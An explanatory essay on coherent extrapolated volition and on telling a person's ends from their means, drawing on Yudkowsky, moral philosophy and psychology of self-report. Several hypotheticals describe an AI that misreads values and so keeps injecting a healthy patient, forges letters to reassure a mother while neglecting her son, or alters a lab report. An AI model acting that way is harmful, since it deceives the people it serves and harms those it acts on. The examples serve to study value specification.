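# Coherent extrapolated volition: separating terminal from instrumental values in one person

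## What does it mean to extrapolate one person's values?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do once somebody knows how to build one safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they hope to be, and it would act where those wishes agree.

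*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) splits the making of a safe AI into several problems. One is the technical problem of giving a program that rewrites itself a goal that survives the rewriting. Another is choosing the goal, and CEV is Yudkowsky's answer to that one. He distrusted short lists of moral principles as an answer, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list of ten leaves out nearly all of them. The people who write the list may also be wrong. If the ancient Greeks had written it, he later remarked, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. A procedure based on what people would come to want at least gives later generations a way to correct its designers.

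Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting procedure, whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a different program, a constitution, or no AI at all. In the same essay, he declared parts of the text obsolete two days after writing them. He had confused designing a starting procedure with describing a pleasant world to live in, and he demoted his rules about how much agreement among people should license how much action. He kept what he had written about the single person, but added that for all he knew he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

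Yudkowsky did not abandon CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry, describes it as the ideal target for a superintelligence whose makers can reliably give it very complicated goals, but a bad target for anyone's first attempt. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a podcast episode from October 2026, the host Liron Shapira still defends CEV as a framework that makes enough room for humanity's consent. His guest, Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, denies that it does. Two papers from the same year keep more distance from CEV. *Position* (2026) also uses an idealised target but bases its minimum standards on things almost any goal requires, such as accuracy and honesty. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

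Before an AI can combine the wishes of billions of people, it needs some account of what each person wishes. Yudkowsky had in mind a model of every individual mind, as detailed as the job requires. The model would approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person think for a year, or watched what the person's opinions became after fifty more years of growing up. He allowed that cruder statistical guesses about whole populations might be enough in practice. Those guesses would still be estimates of what extrapolating each individual would produce, and the essay explains individual extrapolation through the example of one man, Fred.

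### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is does not help Fred by giving him box A just because he asked for it.

The essay describes Fred's mistake in four ways. Opening box A will disappoint him. He will later wish he had taken box B. He would have picked B had he known one simple fact. And he wanted box A only because he guessed that it held the diamond.

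Fred wants the box as a means and the diamond as an end. Correcting his belief about where the diamond is moves him from box A to box B only because he still wants the diamond. If box A had belonged to his grandmother and he wanted it for that reason, whether or not it held the diamond, giving him box B would be a mistake, even though his request and the diamond's location would be the same. The extrapolation therefore depends on why Fred wants the box, which his request does not reveal.

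Three clauses of Yudkowsky's definition apply to a person considered alone. (A further clause, "had grown up farther together", brings in the influence people have on one another.)

"Knew more" covers the box example. "Thought faster" covers cases where the person has all the facts but has not worked through them. For example, Fred plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think, he would find and prefer a neat method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, with more neurons if necessary. In both examples, Fred wants the same thing before and after the improvement, but afterward he has a better way to get it.

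"Were more the people we wished we were" can remove an aim, whereas Fred in front of the boxes only changed how he pursued his. People have desires that they would rather not have, and this clause gives weight to their wish to be without them. Yudkowsky's main example is a murderous hatred that Fred himself would disown. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* has a milder one, in which a campaigner wants green shoes outlawed and believes that he wants this out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of all his emotions at work, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. He would give up the aim because of what he had learned about himself, without learning anything new about shoes.

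The same entry restates individual extrapolation as improving a person in three ways: giving them more knowledge, having them consider more arguments, and increasing their self-knowledge, with some added self-control. It acknowledges that the third raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Individual extrapolation resembles ideal advisor theories in philosophy, on which a person's good is whatever a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them.

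### Spread, muddle and distance

Even an extrapolation with no mistakes can go badly, because the person may not have a definite volition to find. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this and admitted they were ad hoc.

Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, and no feasible amount of computing will make the prediction more certain. Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred gets a banana tomorrow, he will not want it, but if he doesn't get one, he will complain that he wanted it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. Choosing box B is at a short distance, since he will agree as soon as somebody tells him where the diamond is. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find the result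 incomprehensible.

Distance and spread can increase together. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer, so the distance is large. The spread is large too, because the different people Fred might become through that schooling would probably write different programs. Yet some of Fred's present wishes still apply to the AI, since even without ever having seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

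In the 2004 plan, a young AI that encounters too much spread and muddle leaves the question open, calls a programmer, or shuts itself down rather than guessing. Distance from our present selves weakens a recommendation faster than it weakens a warning. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

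When the extrapolation distance is short, a person's reaction also offers a modest check on whether an AI has understood what he wanted. If the AI gives Fred box B and he still protests, after hearing the explanation, that he wanted A, then quite possibly this is the Fred with the grandmother. At a long distance, Fred could not follow the explanation of even a correct extrapolation, so his protest would carry little information. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend never to extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because human beings extrapolate badly and like to meddle. He does not hold a superintelligence to the same limit, so it would work without this check much of the time.

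### Which desires count at all

One more clause in the definition, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", applies to Fred alone. It requires the AI to answer the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before computing what his volition favours. Only the desires he wants included go into the extrapolation.

Defining "wiser" for Fred looks circular, because some version of Fred has to give the definition, and which version is in dispute. Yudkowsky replies that the process must start with the present Fred, not with a wiser Fred who defines the wisdom that made him wiser. The present Fred can say what he counts as wiser. A Fred improved in that direction can then revise the definition, and so on, moving further from the present Fred each round.

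The difference between ends and means already matters at this first step. Suppose Fred tells an AI to disregard his taste for sweets, but only because sweets rot his teeth. If the AI can prevent tooth decay, he no longer has a reason to want that taste disregarded, and an AI that disregarded it anyway would be mistaking a means for an end. Another Fred might give the same answer because he wants to be free of the craving itself, and the AI should then disregard his taste for sweets even if it can protect his teeth.

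### Penicillin

Yudkowsky tried to make the distinction exact in a 2007 blog post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He observed that it is easy to miss in English because we use the same verb for both kinds of value. A man whose sister has pneumonia can say that he wants to save her life and that he wants to give her penicillin. He wants to give her penicillin only because of what he expects it to do, so this is an instrumental value, a means. He wants her to live whether or not anything else comes of it, so this is a terminal value, an end.

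Put that way, the definition has a hole. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the man would not save her, so her life too seems to depend on its consequences. Yudkowsky's remedy is to leave English and write down a simple decision-maker with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, withhold it;
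- a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a probability function P, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action, added up over the outcomes:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

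Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher score and gives the drug. To account for the black hole, we add the outcome "sister recovers, then Earth vanishes" and give it its own, very low utility.

Suppose the man instead becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Swapping the two sets of probabilities represents this well enough. Giving the drug now has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so he will fight to keep the syringe away from his sister. Penicillin has gone from an advantage of 0.6 to a disadvantage of the same size, but the utility of her life is still 1. A change in factual belief changes P, and therefore the value of means such as penicillin, but it doesn't change U, which gives the value of ends such as his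 sister's life.

Means are not among the four parts. They arise when a planner has to work through a chain of events and saves effort by noting that some middle step usually leads to its goal. Someone who wants chocolate wants to drive to the supermarket, so they want to get into the car, and so they want the car keys. If the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they no longer want the keys. They also wouldn't tear off the car door with a steam shovel, even though that would let them get in. The middle step is a shortcut in the calculation, and a sensible planner drops it when it stops leading to the goal. Human values may not all divide this neatly, but the sketch shows what a clean separation would look like.

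Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, has its own terms for terminal and instrumental value. A state's reward is what it gives now, and its value function adds what the agent can expect to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, the middle state has a reward of -1, and the final state has a large positive reward but can only come after the middle one. The middle state therefore has a negative reward but a high value, like a visit to the dentist. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, similarly distinguishes the worth of an end, which belongs to a single event, from the worth of a means, which depends on that event's future.

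### Two ways to sort wrongly

Suppose an AI studies the man with the sick sister and mistakes one of his instrumental values for a terminal one. It values his sister's life at 1 and adds a bonus of 0.1 for penicillin in her bloodstream, as if he wanted that for its own sake. While she is ill, nobody will notice the mistake, because giving the drug now scores 1.0 and withholding it still scores 0.3, so the AI does what the man wants. Then she recovers, and will live whether or not she gets another dose. Withholding the drug now scores 1.0 and giving it scores 1.1, so the AI keeps injecting her even though she is healthy. Any bonus above zero has this effect. With a bonus above 0.6, the AI would keep injecting her even after learning that the drug causes the disease.

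A person who mistakes a means for an end therefore keeps valuing it after it stops being useful, and the clause "knew more" does not correct this. New knowledge about penicillin changes P, but the bonus is in U, which facts about medicine do not change. The bonus also counts the same good twice, once for the recovery and once for the drug that causes it. Marklund and colleagues call this mixing of value into reward "conflation". In their example, an agent that gives the middle state a reward of its own may stay there, incurring a penalty at every step, and hardly ever reach the state that the person wanted.

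The opposite mistake is to treat an end as a means. In the 2007 post, a philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. An AI that accepted this claim would list her belief as the end and her son's welfare as the usual way of producing it. This AI would also behave well as long as keeping the boy safe was the easiest way to reassure his mother. Once it could forge convincing letters from him, it would have no further reason to keep him safe. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. Her goal was a future in which he was alive, and her believing it was not part of that goal.

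If an AI mistakes one of a person's ends for a means, that end drops out of the extrapolation as soon as something else serves its supposed purpose. More knowledge makes this mistake worse. If the AI assumes that a mother values her son only because he reassures her, he matters less in the extrapolation as the AI learns other ways to reassure her.

Both mistakes can start from the same observation. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep serving them even when something tastier would be just as healthy. If it wrongly assumes she eats them only for her health, it will replace her favourite food with dessert.

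An AI has no safe default when it is unsure whether a wish is an end or a means. It will give many means a bonus like the one on penicillin if it treats every doubtful wish as an end. But if it treats every wish as a means, it has no utilities left to multiply by probabilities, so every action has an expected utility of zero.

People don't automatically know which of their own values are terminal and which are instrumental. Yudkowsky suspected that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief to whoever holds them. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that they want less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. An opponent of the ban may want all of these things too, but also care about freedom. Yudkowsky did not say whether freedom is an end for that person or another means.

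## What makes a value an end rather than a means?

Whether freedom is an end for the opponent of the gun ban depends on what an end is. A person can have something as an end without wanting it unconditionally. The man with the sick sister would not save her if it meant losing the Earth, but her life is still one of his ends.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that in the man's place he would not give the penicillin, but would "go off and cry for a while". He would cry because he had given up something he still wanted. So people can give up an end because of what it would require and still want it, whereas they stop wanting a means once it no longer leads to an end.

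Philosophers often distinguish ends from means by where a thing's value comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) imagines someone who keeps asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Asked why that is good, most of us would eventually answer that it just is. If A is good only because of B, B because of C, and so on down to Z, then all the value in the chain comes from Z, and a shorter route to Z would lose none of it. An AI working for the person could also take the shorter route, provided it knew which of the person's values was Z.

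### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The encyclopedia's chain is about what is good, while extrapolation starts from what somebody wants. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), warns against confusing the two. She separates the question of whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from the question of where its worth comes from. A thing is intrinsically good if it has its worth in itself, and extrinsically good if it gets its worth from an outside source. The usual contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value takes one term from each distinction.

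On the traditional view, to value a thing for its own sake is to value it for the properties it has in itself. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) lists Korsgaard among the philosophers who disagree. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer, and they may list the coat with adventure and travel among the things they want. Yet nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on money and on what mink stands for. Other philosophers' examples include the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

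Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of these three objects can have value as an end. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because it was useful in bringing about something good. Its value therefore depends on the value of something else, which is what "for its own sake" was meant to rule out. The same is true of the coat, which is valued for its warmth, and of the dress, which people would not treasure in the same way if Diana had been a villain. A looser definition could exclude only things whose value comes entirely from something else, but Tucker answers that a knife would then qualify, since its usefulness depends partly on its shape. He prefers to call the value of all three objects sentimental.

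This is hard to answer as an argument about worth, but it matters less for extrapolation, which requires predicting what a person would accept as a substitute for something she values. If winters became warm, the owner of the mink coat might lose interest in it. But if someone offered her a parka that was just as warm, she would keep the mink. A person who wanted the coat purely as a means to warmth would let it go in both cases. An AI that swapped the owner's mink for the parka would therefore have misunderstood her, whatever philosophers call the value she places on it.

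People can value something for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. The ring has effects, such as making him uneasy when he glimpses it while flirting, but he doesn't value it for them. Langton concludes that he values it neither as an end nor as a means. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) classifies mementos differently, on the grounds that people value the connection to someone in its own right. The encyclopedia gives another example of valuing something that isn't a means: a patient is glad of a good test result, which indicates health but does nothing to produce it. An AI that mistook the good result for one of the patient's ends could satisfy that end by altering the laboratory's report.

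In *Distinguished Distinctions*, Pakaluk (2007) suspected a deeper problem because one of Korsgaard's contrasts describes people's attitudes while the other describes the worth of things. This difference is useful for extrapolating one person's values. Langton explains that for Kant, people always value happiness for its own sake, but it is good only when a good will accompanies it. An AI can record that Fred values his happiness as an end without first settling whether Kant was right about its worth. If Fred would agree with Kant after more thought, the extrapolation can include that agreement as a later result.

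### Parts, conditions and mixtures

Suppose a woman wants a good holiday in Lisbon, and wants Thursday evening there to be good. The evening is part of the holiday rather than a means of producing it, even if she cares about the evening only for what it adds to the whole trip. People can skip a means if they already have its result, but they can't skip every evening and still have the holiday.

Treating the evening as an end in addition to the holiday causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with arithmetic that we can apply to the trip. Suppose the holiday consists of three good evenings worth 10, 20 and 30, for a total of 60. Each pair of evenings is also a part of the holiday, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. If we count the pairs too, the same holiday is worth 180. The penicillin bonus caused the same double counting, but here nobody has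 mistaken a means for an end.

One remedy is to count only the smallest parts that have value of their own. This works if the value of each evening doesn't depend on the others, but often it does. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. C. D. Broad's example was two tunes that are each pleasant alone but sound horrible when played together. Similarly, a third seafood dinner in a row may add less than the first. In such cases the AI has to assign a value to the whole holiday, as Yudkowsky's 2007 sketch assigns utilities to complete outcomes.

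Assigning utilities to complete outcomes also allows for ends that hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a father wants his daughter to visit, but only if she wants to come. His utilities might be 1 for a willing visit, 0.5 for no visit and 0 for a reluctant one. He wants neither the visit nor her willingness as a means to the other. His wish for a visit depends on circumstances, as a wish for a means does, but the condition is part of his utilities rather than his probabilities. News about his daughter's mood changes which outcome he expects but not the utility he gives each one. An AI that recorded "daughter visits" as an end with a single utility would bring her even against her will.

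People also want the same thing in more than one way, and Langton sees nothing to rule out any combination. Suppose a man walks to work partly because he likes walking and partly for his heart. The walk itself is worth 0.2 to him, good health is worth 1, and walking raises his chance of good health by 0.3. Walking then has an advantage of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 over taking the bus. If a drug protected his heart just as well, so that walking no longer changed the odds, the advantage would fall to 0.2, which still gives him some reason to walk. An AI that had classified the walk only as a means would put him on the bus, and one that had classified it only as an end would keep weighting it at 0.5.

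### Money and virtue

As a hedonist, John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why many people seem to want other things for their own sakes. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), he answered that people can come to want virtue and money as parts of happiness.

Money starts as a pure means, worth only what it will buy. But people who have long associated it with the things they enjoy may end up wanting to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that for these people, money had turned from a means to happiness into one of its ingredients. He thought people come to value virtue in the same way, first for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents, and later for itself. But he wanted society to encourage the love of virtue as far as possible, while he thought the love of money can make a person harmful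 to others.

"Part of happiness" can mean two things, and an AI would treat a miser differently depending on which one it used. If happiness means a pleasant feeling, the coins are a cause of it, and the AI could give him the feeling without the coins. If happiness means a life that contains whatever the person wants for its own sake, he needs the coins themselves. On this second reading, Mill has described how a new end can arise, but the claim that happiness is the only end rules out very little, since almost anything could be a part of happiness.

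Langton calls the miser foolish for valuing money for its own sake. The miser may be foolish, and he might agree if he reflected on it. His agreement would be a reason for the extrapolation to drop the wish under the clause about being more the people we wished we were, but it would not be evidence that he wants money only as a means. Telling him that coins buy nothing on a desert island would not stop him wanting them. Whether psychologists and neuroscientists have observed means turning into ends in this way is a separate, empirical question.

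### Does everything lead to something else?

The American pragmatist John Dewey attacked the distinction between ends and means. He argued that the world keeps changing, and the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next. For example, a student works towards a degree, then uses it to find a job. Since every end is also a means to what follows, Dewey thought it a mistake to look for a timeless list of things worth having for their own sakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this argument to his work of 1922, and he returned to it in *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

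Much of this is compatible with there being ends. A thing can lead to something further without a person wanting it only for that reason, as with the man who walks to work. But Dewey has a point against an extrapolation in which the list of Fred's ends is permanently fixed. Reaching an end changes Fred's situation, and he may then care about things that were not on the list.

Monroe Beardsley, a later philosopher, went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He thought that even if something had value in itself, we could not know that it did, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia replies that not knowing which things have such value doesn't show that nothing has it. This is a fair defence of the concept, but knowing that a person has ends is little help to an AI that cannot find out what they are.

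### Networks and genes

In 2010, a critic of the distinction proposed on LessWrong that values form a network with no fixed starting points. Suppose a woman wants to marry her boyfriend and also wants to make him happy. She still wants both if she learns that marriage would not make him happier, or even that it would make him less happy, though in the second case the two wishes conflict. Neither wish is simply a means to the other. On this proposal, the values that look ultimate are just the wishes at the edge of whatever part of the network we are examining. Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* gives a milder example, in which a student wants good grades to get a job, and the job counts as the end only because the example stops there.

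The marriage example doesn't require a network without ends, because a woman with two ends that sometimes compete would behave the same way. The claim about edges is more serious, because it suggests that further inquiry would always turn up another "for the sake of". If the inquiry never reached an end, there would be no value from which to calculate the value of the means. A circle of pure means wouldn't provide one. If someone wants A only for B, B only for C, and C only for A, and each step succeeds nine times in ten, then the value of A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 times the value of A. This is possible only if A is worth nothing, in which case B and C are worth nothing too.

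But a mind could skip this arithmetic and keep a strength for each wish without ever checking where that strength came from. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this in his 2007 post, where he calls human values a "mishmash" and doubts that we store the history of how we acquired each one. He still expects that we could trace many of them to their sources with enough care. The 2010 critic suspects that the values we call terminal are instrumental values we haven't thought about enough.

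Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses a comparison with evolution to explain how some values could seem to be ends even if none are. No gene is terminal in the sense that the others exist to pass it on. But a biologist who sorted an organism's genes into terminal ones and instrumental ones, which help it reproduce, could predict quite well which genes change and which stay the same. The genes for chlorophyll might go in the terminal group, since they hardly ever change while other genes adapt around them. Such genes stay the same because they arose early, others came to depend on them, and replacing them would now break too much.

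Ngo thinks that human values develop similarly. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies that serve them. Those strategies harden into values, which then have strategies of their own. We could then describe a person by saying which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without dividing the goals into ends and means. If he is right, the clause "knew more" would change a person's values less than the penicillin example suggests. A person who learns that the original reason for a value was mistaken may keep the value anyway, because so many other values and strategies now depend on it.

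This predicts too much as a complete account. Many people work for decades at jobs they would leave the day they no longer needed the money, so a strategy can serve its purpose for a long time without becoming a value. People also fall in love with things the first time they try them, before those things could have served any strategy. The comparison fits some values well, perhaps including the miser's, but fits others badly.

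Defenders of the distinction reply that it applies to any agent that pursues goals, however its brain works, because we can always write down utilities for outcomes and probabilities for the results of actions, and then see which wishes depend on which. We can, but this shows little about human minds, because with enough freedom in choosing the utilities, we can describe anything that way. Even a stone fits if we give 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. A description can also predict well without matching anything in the thing it describes, as the genes example shows. And more than one description may fit the same behavior, since while the sister is ill, an AI that values penicillin for its own sake behaves exactly like one that doesn't.

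The reply does show that an AI which chooses by expected utility has to divide a person's wishes in some way, but not that the person has already divided them or that only one division would be faithful. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The critics have made it plausible that the mind has no clean list of ends, but they haven't shown that all wishes depend on their consequences in the same way. A mother's wish for her son's safety plainly doesn't depend on its consequences the way a wish for car keys does.

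### A definition with degrees

As a working definition, a person wants something as an end to the extent that they would still want it if they could get everything they expect it to bring about in some other way. Because this definition depends on how the want would change, it doesn't require the brain to label wants as ends or means. It also leaves open whether people can say how their wants would change.

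It helps to compare this change with another, in which the thing simply stops having its expected effects.

| What the person wants | If it stops having those effects | If they can get the same effects another way |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin for a sick sister | They stop wanting it | They stop wanting it |
| The sister's life | They still want it | They still want it |
| A mink coat | They may stop wanting it | They still want it |
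| A walk to work | They want it less | They want it less |

The right-hand column determines how far something is an end. Where the columns differ, as they do for the coat, the person has an end only under a certain condition, and an AI should keep track of both.

The definition doesn't depend on how much a person would give up for something, so the sister's life remains an end for a man who would not trade the Earth for it. It also doesn't depend on how the person came to want the thing. If the miser would still want his coins in a world where everything they buy is free, money is now an end for him. Rudolph would not give up his ring for another reliable reminder of his wife, so it is a conditional end, contrary to Langton's classification. Thursday evening in Lisbon is also an end, because being part of the holiday is not an effect of the evening.

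The extent is easy to state for the walk to work, where 0.2 of the original 0.5, or two fifths, remains. It is harder to state for dinner in Lisbon, because how much the woman would still want it depends on where she ate on the other nights. The AI cannot give it a number until it knows the rest of the holiday.

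## Can people say which of their values are ends?

Suppose Fred wants to be rich. By the working definition, wealth is an end for him to the extent that he would want it even if he could get its benefits elsewhere. We could ask him why he wants to be rich, or how he would feel about wealth that lacked some of its usual effects, but he may not know the answer to either question.

### Asking why

Market researchers have long used a method called laddering to find out why people want things. An interviewer asks why a product's feature matters, then why that answer matters, and so on. The aim is to uncover what Jonathan Gutman described in 1982 as a means-end chain, in which a shopper connects the feature to the consequences of using the product, and those consequences to personal values. In an example that Gutman published with Thomas Reynolds in 1988, a woman prefers flavoured crisps because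 they taste strong. The strong taste makes her eat fewer, so she won't get fat and will have a better figure, and her ladder ends at self-esteem.

Fred might say he wants wealth so he can leave his job, and wants to leave his job so nobody tells him how to spend his day. If an interviewer asks why he wants that, he might say he just does. The interviewer would then record wealth as a means and independence as an end.

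But Fred may have stopped there because he ran out of words or got tired of the question. If the interviewer presses him, he may add that independence would make him happy, and almost any ladder can be extended to happiness. His answers may also go round in a circle. For example, he may want money for security, security so that he can sleep, sleep so that he can work well, and good work because it earns money. If he wanted each of these only as a means to the next, none would be worth anything to him, so he probably wants at least one of them for a reason he has left out.

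Laddering also tends to miss ends that people value for their usefulness as well as for themselves. The man who walks to work partly for pleasure and partly for his heart may answer "for my heart", and the interviewer will then ask about his heart without learning that he likes walking. Interviewers can ask for other reasons at each step, but people may still take "why" as a request for a purpose and feel that "I just like it" doesn't answer the question.

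### Taking away the consequences

G. E. Moore proposed a different test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). We decide whether something is good in itself by asking whether it would still be good if it existed in complete isolation. He imagined a beautiful world and a hideous one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Moore was asking what is good, but we can use the same exercise to ask what a person wants.

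Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, uses biodiversity as an example. People might value it because it keeps ecosystems stable, adds to scientific knowledge or serves human interests. Someone who cares only about these benefits may campaign for the same nature reserves as someone who values species for their own sake, because biodiversity usually brings the benefits. To tell the two motives apart, Gloor considers a rare rodent species that makes no difference to anything else. Someone who would still want to save it seems to value biodiversity as an end, while someone who is indifferent probably valued biodiversity for its usual benefits.

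Another way to isolate a value is to compare two cases that differ in only one respect. On the Free Range Podcast, the philosopher Ronald Sandler compares killing 1,000 common pigeons with killing the last 1,000 members of a species, and he thinks wiping out the species is worse. The number of animals is the same, so his judgment must depend on something else. That could be the survival of the species itself, but it could also be what scientists might learn from its last members that they can't learn from pigeons.

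Wealth is harder to isolate than a rodent, because money is a claim on what other people make and do, and if Fred were alone in the universe his money would be only paper. An interviewer therefore has to take away the effects of wealth one at a time, asking whether Fred would still want it if it no longer led to a particular result. Yudkowsky recommends questions like this in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, saying that dilemmas of the form "Would you do X if Y" can often show where our values came from. He also warns that badly chosen dilemmas mislead, and calls the whole project error-prone "cognitive archaeology".

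To fit the working definition, the interviewer should ask Fred whether he would want to be rich if he were free from his job anyway, not whether he would want to be rich if wealth could not free him from it. Suppose he rates his wish for wealth at 10. He would lower the rating to 6 if he had a guaranteed income without working, and to 2 if his brothers also respected him as much as they would respect a rich man. Guaranteed medical care would not change it further. The remaining 2 may mean that wealth is partly an end for him, or it may come from an effect that neither he nor the interviewer has thought of, such as the pleasure of outdoing a neighbour.

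### When people don't accept the imagined case

People may also fail to imagine the situation a question describes. Someone who is told that the rodent does nothing for its ecosystem may still half believe that every species does something. Philosophers have the same worry about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which people may refuse to enter because they expect it to break down.

Psychologists have debated a similar problem in research on "moral dumbfounding", in which people stick to a moral judgment after losing their reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students for an unpublished study in 2000. In one of their stories, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most of the students condemned this. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional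 damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but still condemned the act, and said they could not explain why.

If the students accepted the story, their wish that siblings not have sex behaves like an end, because they kept it after every consequence they could name had been ruled out. Yet they had presented it as a way to prevent harm, so laddering would have classified it as a means.

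Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) doubted that people accept the story. Many of their participants did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm, and others objected that incest violates a social norm, which is a reason even if the interviewer doesn't count it as one. After allowing for both, they found one dumbfounded participant among 53. People who still expect harm haven't carried out the isolation test, so we can't tell from their verdict whether they would object to harmless incest. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later replied that people who cite harm or a norm in this case often fail to apply the same principle to other cases. These people may have found the principle after reaching their verdict. An interviewer who uses an imagined case should at least ask afterward whether the person believed it.

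### Reasons made up on the spot

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) presents the classic evidence that people invent reasons for what they do. In one of the studies it describes, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned its position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

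Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with general theories about why anyone would behave that way. Fred's answer that he wants wealth for independence may be one of these theories, since a stranger could have guessed it. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does, so Fred is probably right that he wants to be rich, even if he is wrong about why. Their evidence therefore counts more against laddering, which relies on Fred to identify causes, than against asking him whether he would still want wealth under other conditions. His answer to that would be an evaluation, although of a situation he has never been in.

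People can even explain choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this "choice blindness".

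In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found the same effect with moral opinions, which suggests that it doesn't occur only because people care too little about faces to keep track of which one they chose. They gave 160 people a questionnaire with 12 moral statements and secretly reversed the meaning of two of them after the participants had answered. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

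People may still have stable values to report. Many participants noticed at least one of the changes, and a mother would surely notice if her form said she agreed that her son's life doesn't matter. But an interviewer cannot tell a true reason from an invented one by how fluent or sincere it sounds, and Fred's agreement with a summary of what he said is weak evidence that the summary is right.

### Rating lists of values

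Questionnaires can avoid asking for reasons. The best-known questionnaire that uses the words "terminal" and "instrumental" is the one the psychologist Milton Rokeach described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). It has one list of 18 terminal values, such as freedom, wisdom and true friendship, and another of 18 instrumental values, such as being honest, ambitious or polite. People rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Fred's wish for wealth would appear on the terminal list as "a comfortable life", which Rokeach explained as a prosperous one.

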